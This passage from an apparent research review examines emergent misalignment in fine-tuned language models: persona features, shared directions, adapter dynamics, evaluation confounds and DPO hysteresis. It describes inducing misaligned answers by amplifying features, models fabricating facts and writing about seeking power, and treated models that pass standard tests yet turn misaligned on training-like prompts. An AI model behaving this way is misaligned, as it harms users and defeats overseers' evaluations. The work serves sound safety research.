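To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
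3. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated them most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature recurred across datasets, and the change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

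The evidence on timing is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. When only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, the feature had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. But each mixture was a separate, completed training run, so the feature rose before the score as the share of incorrect examples increased, not as training progressed. A score with a threshold would also lag behind a gradual change, like the all-or-nothing metrics discussed earlier.

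Part of the search worked without labels. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. But they would have needed a measure of the misbehaviour to find out which of those 100 mattered. They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what the misbehaviour was and a grader could detect it easily.

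Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models and three kinds of bad advice. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel. They chose 126 features from those that had shifted most, because their descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment or safety. Amplifying 25 of these produced misaligned answers. In one model, amplifying a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent, whereas fine-tuning had reached at most 35 per cent.

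They also amplified randomly chosen features from the same pool in three of the models. The best misalignment rates averaged at most 0.2 per cent for the random features and between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent for the chosen ones. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to certain features. But the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect, so an automatic search for the largest shifts would often have picked the wrong features. Finding the right ones depended largely on human judgement about the features' descriptions.

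In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that most strongly caused misalignment did not consistently realign the fine-tuned versions. Amplifying a feature can be enough to produce misaligned answers even if fine-tuning produced them through a different mechanism. Vetter and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

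### A shared direction

A direction in activation space is a simpler candidate, because finding one does not require a sparse autoencoder. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and risky sports advice. For each of 50 prompts, they had one aligned and one misaligned answer. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over each answer and computed

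v = (1/50) Σ (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

where h is the average activation for one answer and the sum runs over the prompts.

They then asked which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, push the activations in this direction. They copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved towards v. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models, whereas random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average. Some overlap is unsurprising, however, because the models started from the same weights and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model.

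To test whether the heads matter, the researchers had each model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

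The answers did not become less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions for finance and sports are too large to dismiss as noise. The medical result is less convincing because more than half of the misalignment remained.

Haseeb and Tahir warn that the direction may also encode differences in content or style between the two sets of answers. They compared finished models with the original, so their results do not show when the direction became important during training.

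### A turn in the adapter weights

The third proposed variable does concern timing. Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the smallest version, known as rank 1, the adapter changes one weight matrix W to

W + cBA

where B is a column of numbers, A is a row of numbers, and c is a constant. All of the change in the model's behaviour then comes from two vectors, whose paths researchers can follow step by step.

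Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe an earlier report by Turner and colleagues of a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes in such a model. They adopted the earlier team's test for a turn. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the test computes the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in the same direction and +1 if it reverses. For example, if the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the two differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, so the cosine is 0.

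Rao and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a safe and a risky answer. They trained the model in three phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers. If the turn marks a change in conduct, it should appear each time the conduct changes. They used a rank-1 adapter and a much larger one, and measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

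The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first risky phase. The spike did not match the misalignment scores, and it did not recur in the safe phase or the second risky phase. The cosine rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, with larger swings in later phases. Rao and colleagues saw this pattern with both adapters and concluded that the cosine may not add insight into the model's behaviour.

This is good evidence that the turn is not a general marker of changes in conduct. It is weaker evidence about the first change, because one of a new adapter's two vectors normally starts at zero and gets a direction only through training, whereas in later phases it already has one. Repeating the first phase with many random seeds would test that case better. The comparison with behaviour is also imperfect, because the spike came from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues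 compare it with appear to come from the larger one.

Even if a turn recurred in every run, it could only be used to detect a transition. The cosine can return to −1 afterwards, so its value does not indicate whether the model is now aligned or misaligned. The magnetisation, by contrast, keeps a different value on each side of the transition.

### Answer length and prompt length

Rao and colleagues' results on realignment depended on an unintended difference in their data: the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. With this difference present, 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even after a second round of risky training, which looked like a lasting effect of its history. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the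 model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

Answer length is a confounder here, like the energy that Ising classifiers used in place of the magnetisation. A search for internal variables on the unmatched data could easily have found one that tracks long answers, which researchers could have mistaken for alignment. Wang and colleagues also reported that only 35 training steps of four examples each nearly eliminated the misalignment. That result may also depend on answer length, which would be worth checking.

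Measured misalignment also depends on the length of the test prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) examines why studies disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from the evaluation. Lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the misalignment measured in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. An internal variable that matches the misalignment rate on short prompts may therefore not match it on long ones.

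The same work identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a given set of harmless examples will prevent the effect. Rewriting examples so that they fell inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. This evidence is useful because it involves both a prediction and an intervention on the training data, but the region does not predict which state a model is in.

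A low misalignment rate can also be misleading if the model now misbehaves only on certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies, including further fine-tuning on good examples. Treated models that behaved well in standard tests could still become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Researchers who claim that an internal variable has returned to normal should therefore check it on such prompts too.

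### Why training may favour the broad change

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and accept that it occurs, despite the problems with the adapter test and the realignment data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) offers an explanation of why it happens. A model could learn to give bad advice in one field and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers obtained this narrow solution by adding a training penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also found that different fine-tuned models converge on the same direction for general misalignment.

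The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. In the free-energy formula described earlier, a lower loss and a lower local learning coefficient each favour a solution. If robustness to perturbations corresponds to a low coefficient, both terms would favour the general solution. This would explain why training tends to end up there, with or without a sharp transition.

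The change seems to be mostly gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. The researchers tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. They also found that the overlap between activations for training prompts and test prompts, measured before the narrow fine-tuning began, could help explain the alignment scores afterwards. Because this overlap is measured in advance, it cannot be a side effect of the fine-tuning, but it describes the model's susceptibility rather than its current state.

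Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, made the most detailed measurements of timing, evaluating Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after every two training steps. With bad medical data, the model began to fabricate facts almost immediately and gave malicious answers later. They propose using fabrication as an early warning, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. That lead is hard to reconcile with their finding that malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. The warning would also have been false for mathematics, where fabrication rose but malicious answers stayed close to zero. Because fabrication is a behaviour, these results are not yet evidence that an internal variable changes first.

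### Hysteresis under preference optimisation

Two other studies of post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, borrow more directly from physics. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for sudden jumps and hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. A magnet shows hysteresis when its magnetisation depends on past fields as well as the current one. Hysteresis in training would mean that the current settings alone do not determine the model's state.

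The control parameter was β, a constant in the DPO loss. Pollanen trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, at 13 values of β and measured how strongly they preferred correct answers on small sets of test questions. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to align, although in the standard derivation of DPO a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Only one of the three models, Mistral-7B, showed a sharp change. Its average preference on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. The positive averages were between 0.04 and 0.16, and the standard deviation across five random seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so noise could explain much of this pattern. The average also hides differences between questions, such as at β = 0.010, where the model strongly preferred the correct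 answer to one question and the wrong answers to the other two.

For the hysteresis test, Pollanen compared two ways of reaching β = 0.01:

- Some models trained for 200 steps at 0.01.
- Others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01.

Across five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the direct route and −0.12 for the indirect one. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and a test with weaker assumptions gave p = 0.0625. The final state may depend on the training path, but the indirect group also trained for twice as long. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of the higher β from that of extra training.

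Pollanen describes the physics vocabulary as "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion". This is appropriate because the study did not vary the size of one system or look for a large-size limit. The test questions measured abilities such as logic and arithmetic, so any hysteresis, even if confirmed, would be in those abilities rather than in a goal.

### The collapse of random choices

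The second study found a more regular change. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked language models from two families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the roll of a die. For each of 15 tasks, they began the model's reply in 100 different ways and collected 2,000 valid answers for each beginning.

Before post-training, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the wording. One beginning might lead the model to favour 7, and another to favour 1. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, nearly all the wordings gave the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the original model had already produced for one of the wordings. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed and compare the change to a liquid crystallising. They measured it with the ratio

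r = (largest distance from the seed after fine-tuning) / (largest distance from the seed before fine-tuning)

where the distance between two distributions is the average squared difference between their probabilities. This ratio dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Later stages of post-training mostly concentrated probability on options that were already likely under the seed.

The spread between wordings is a plausible order parameter for this change because it is large in one state and small in the other. But Samanta and colleagues had only four checkpoints per family, one for the original model and one after each stage of post-training. The spread collapsed during supervised fine-tuning, and the checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether this happened suddenly or gradually.

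The claim about a seed is also weaker than it may appear. Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after fine-tuning, as the closest match among 100 candidates, and a die has only six outcomes, so a fairly close match is easy to find. They found that a seed from one family could match the other family's collapse, but they selected that seed in the same way. They suggest trying to identify the seed before fine-tuning, which would be a real prediction. Their method also worked less well for random numbers from 1 to 500, which have many more possible outcomes.

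### A persona, a style or a goal

Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation of emergent misalignment. They propose that a model learns many personas from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those that make bad advice more likely. Because these personas also involve other kinds of misconduct, the model starts to misbehave in other ways too. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the model acquires a character-level disposition, citing changes in behaviour that are coherent and persistent while its general abilities remain intact.

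A single persona does not fit all the evidence. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose "misaligned" in at least 96 per cent of trials. Models trained on flawed code, security advice or legal advice always chose "aligned", even though they also gave harmful answers. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so a variable that tracks one could miss a change in the other.

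Wang and colleagues' own results also point to several variables. Amplifying the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of misconduct seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

Some of these features may represent style more than intention. Six of Wang and colleagues' ten strongest features relate to sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and amplifying the toxic persona feature produced answers like those of a comically evil character. Vetter and colleagues found that the form of the training text matters. Training on human-written web documents that strongly activated the persona features did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material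 did. In Gemma 3 27B, these pairs gave a misalignment rate of up to 10 per cent. Pairs based on random documents gave 4 per cent at the same training settings, so the content also mattered.

A persona could still include a goal. Many of the features that produced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments led the models to write about seeking power and control. But a model playing a villain can describe a plan for gaining power without selecting its actions to carry the plan out. Most of the evaluations discussed here score a single written answer, which is not enough to distinguish a model that pursues such a plan from one that only describes it.

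Researchers could test whether a persona feature tracks a goal or a style by amplifying it while the model works as an agent on a task whose outcome they can measure without judging its prose. Suppose the model is choosing investments for a user, and amplifying the feature makes it choose investments that benefit someone else. They could then block its first method and change the wording of the task. If the model competently found another way to benefit the same person, the feature would be a much better candidate for a goal variable. If the model only became ruder or more careless, the feature would be tracking a style.
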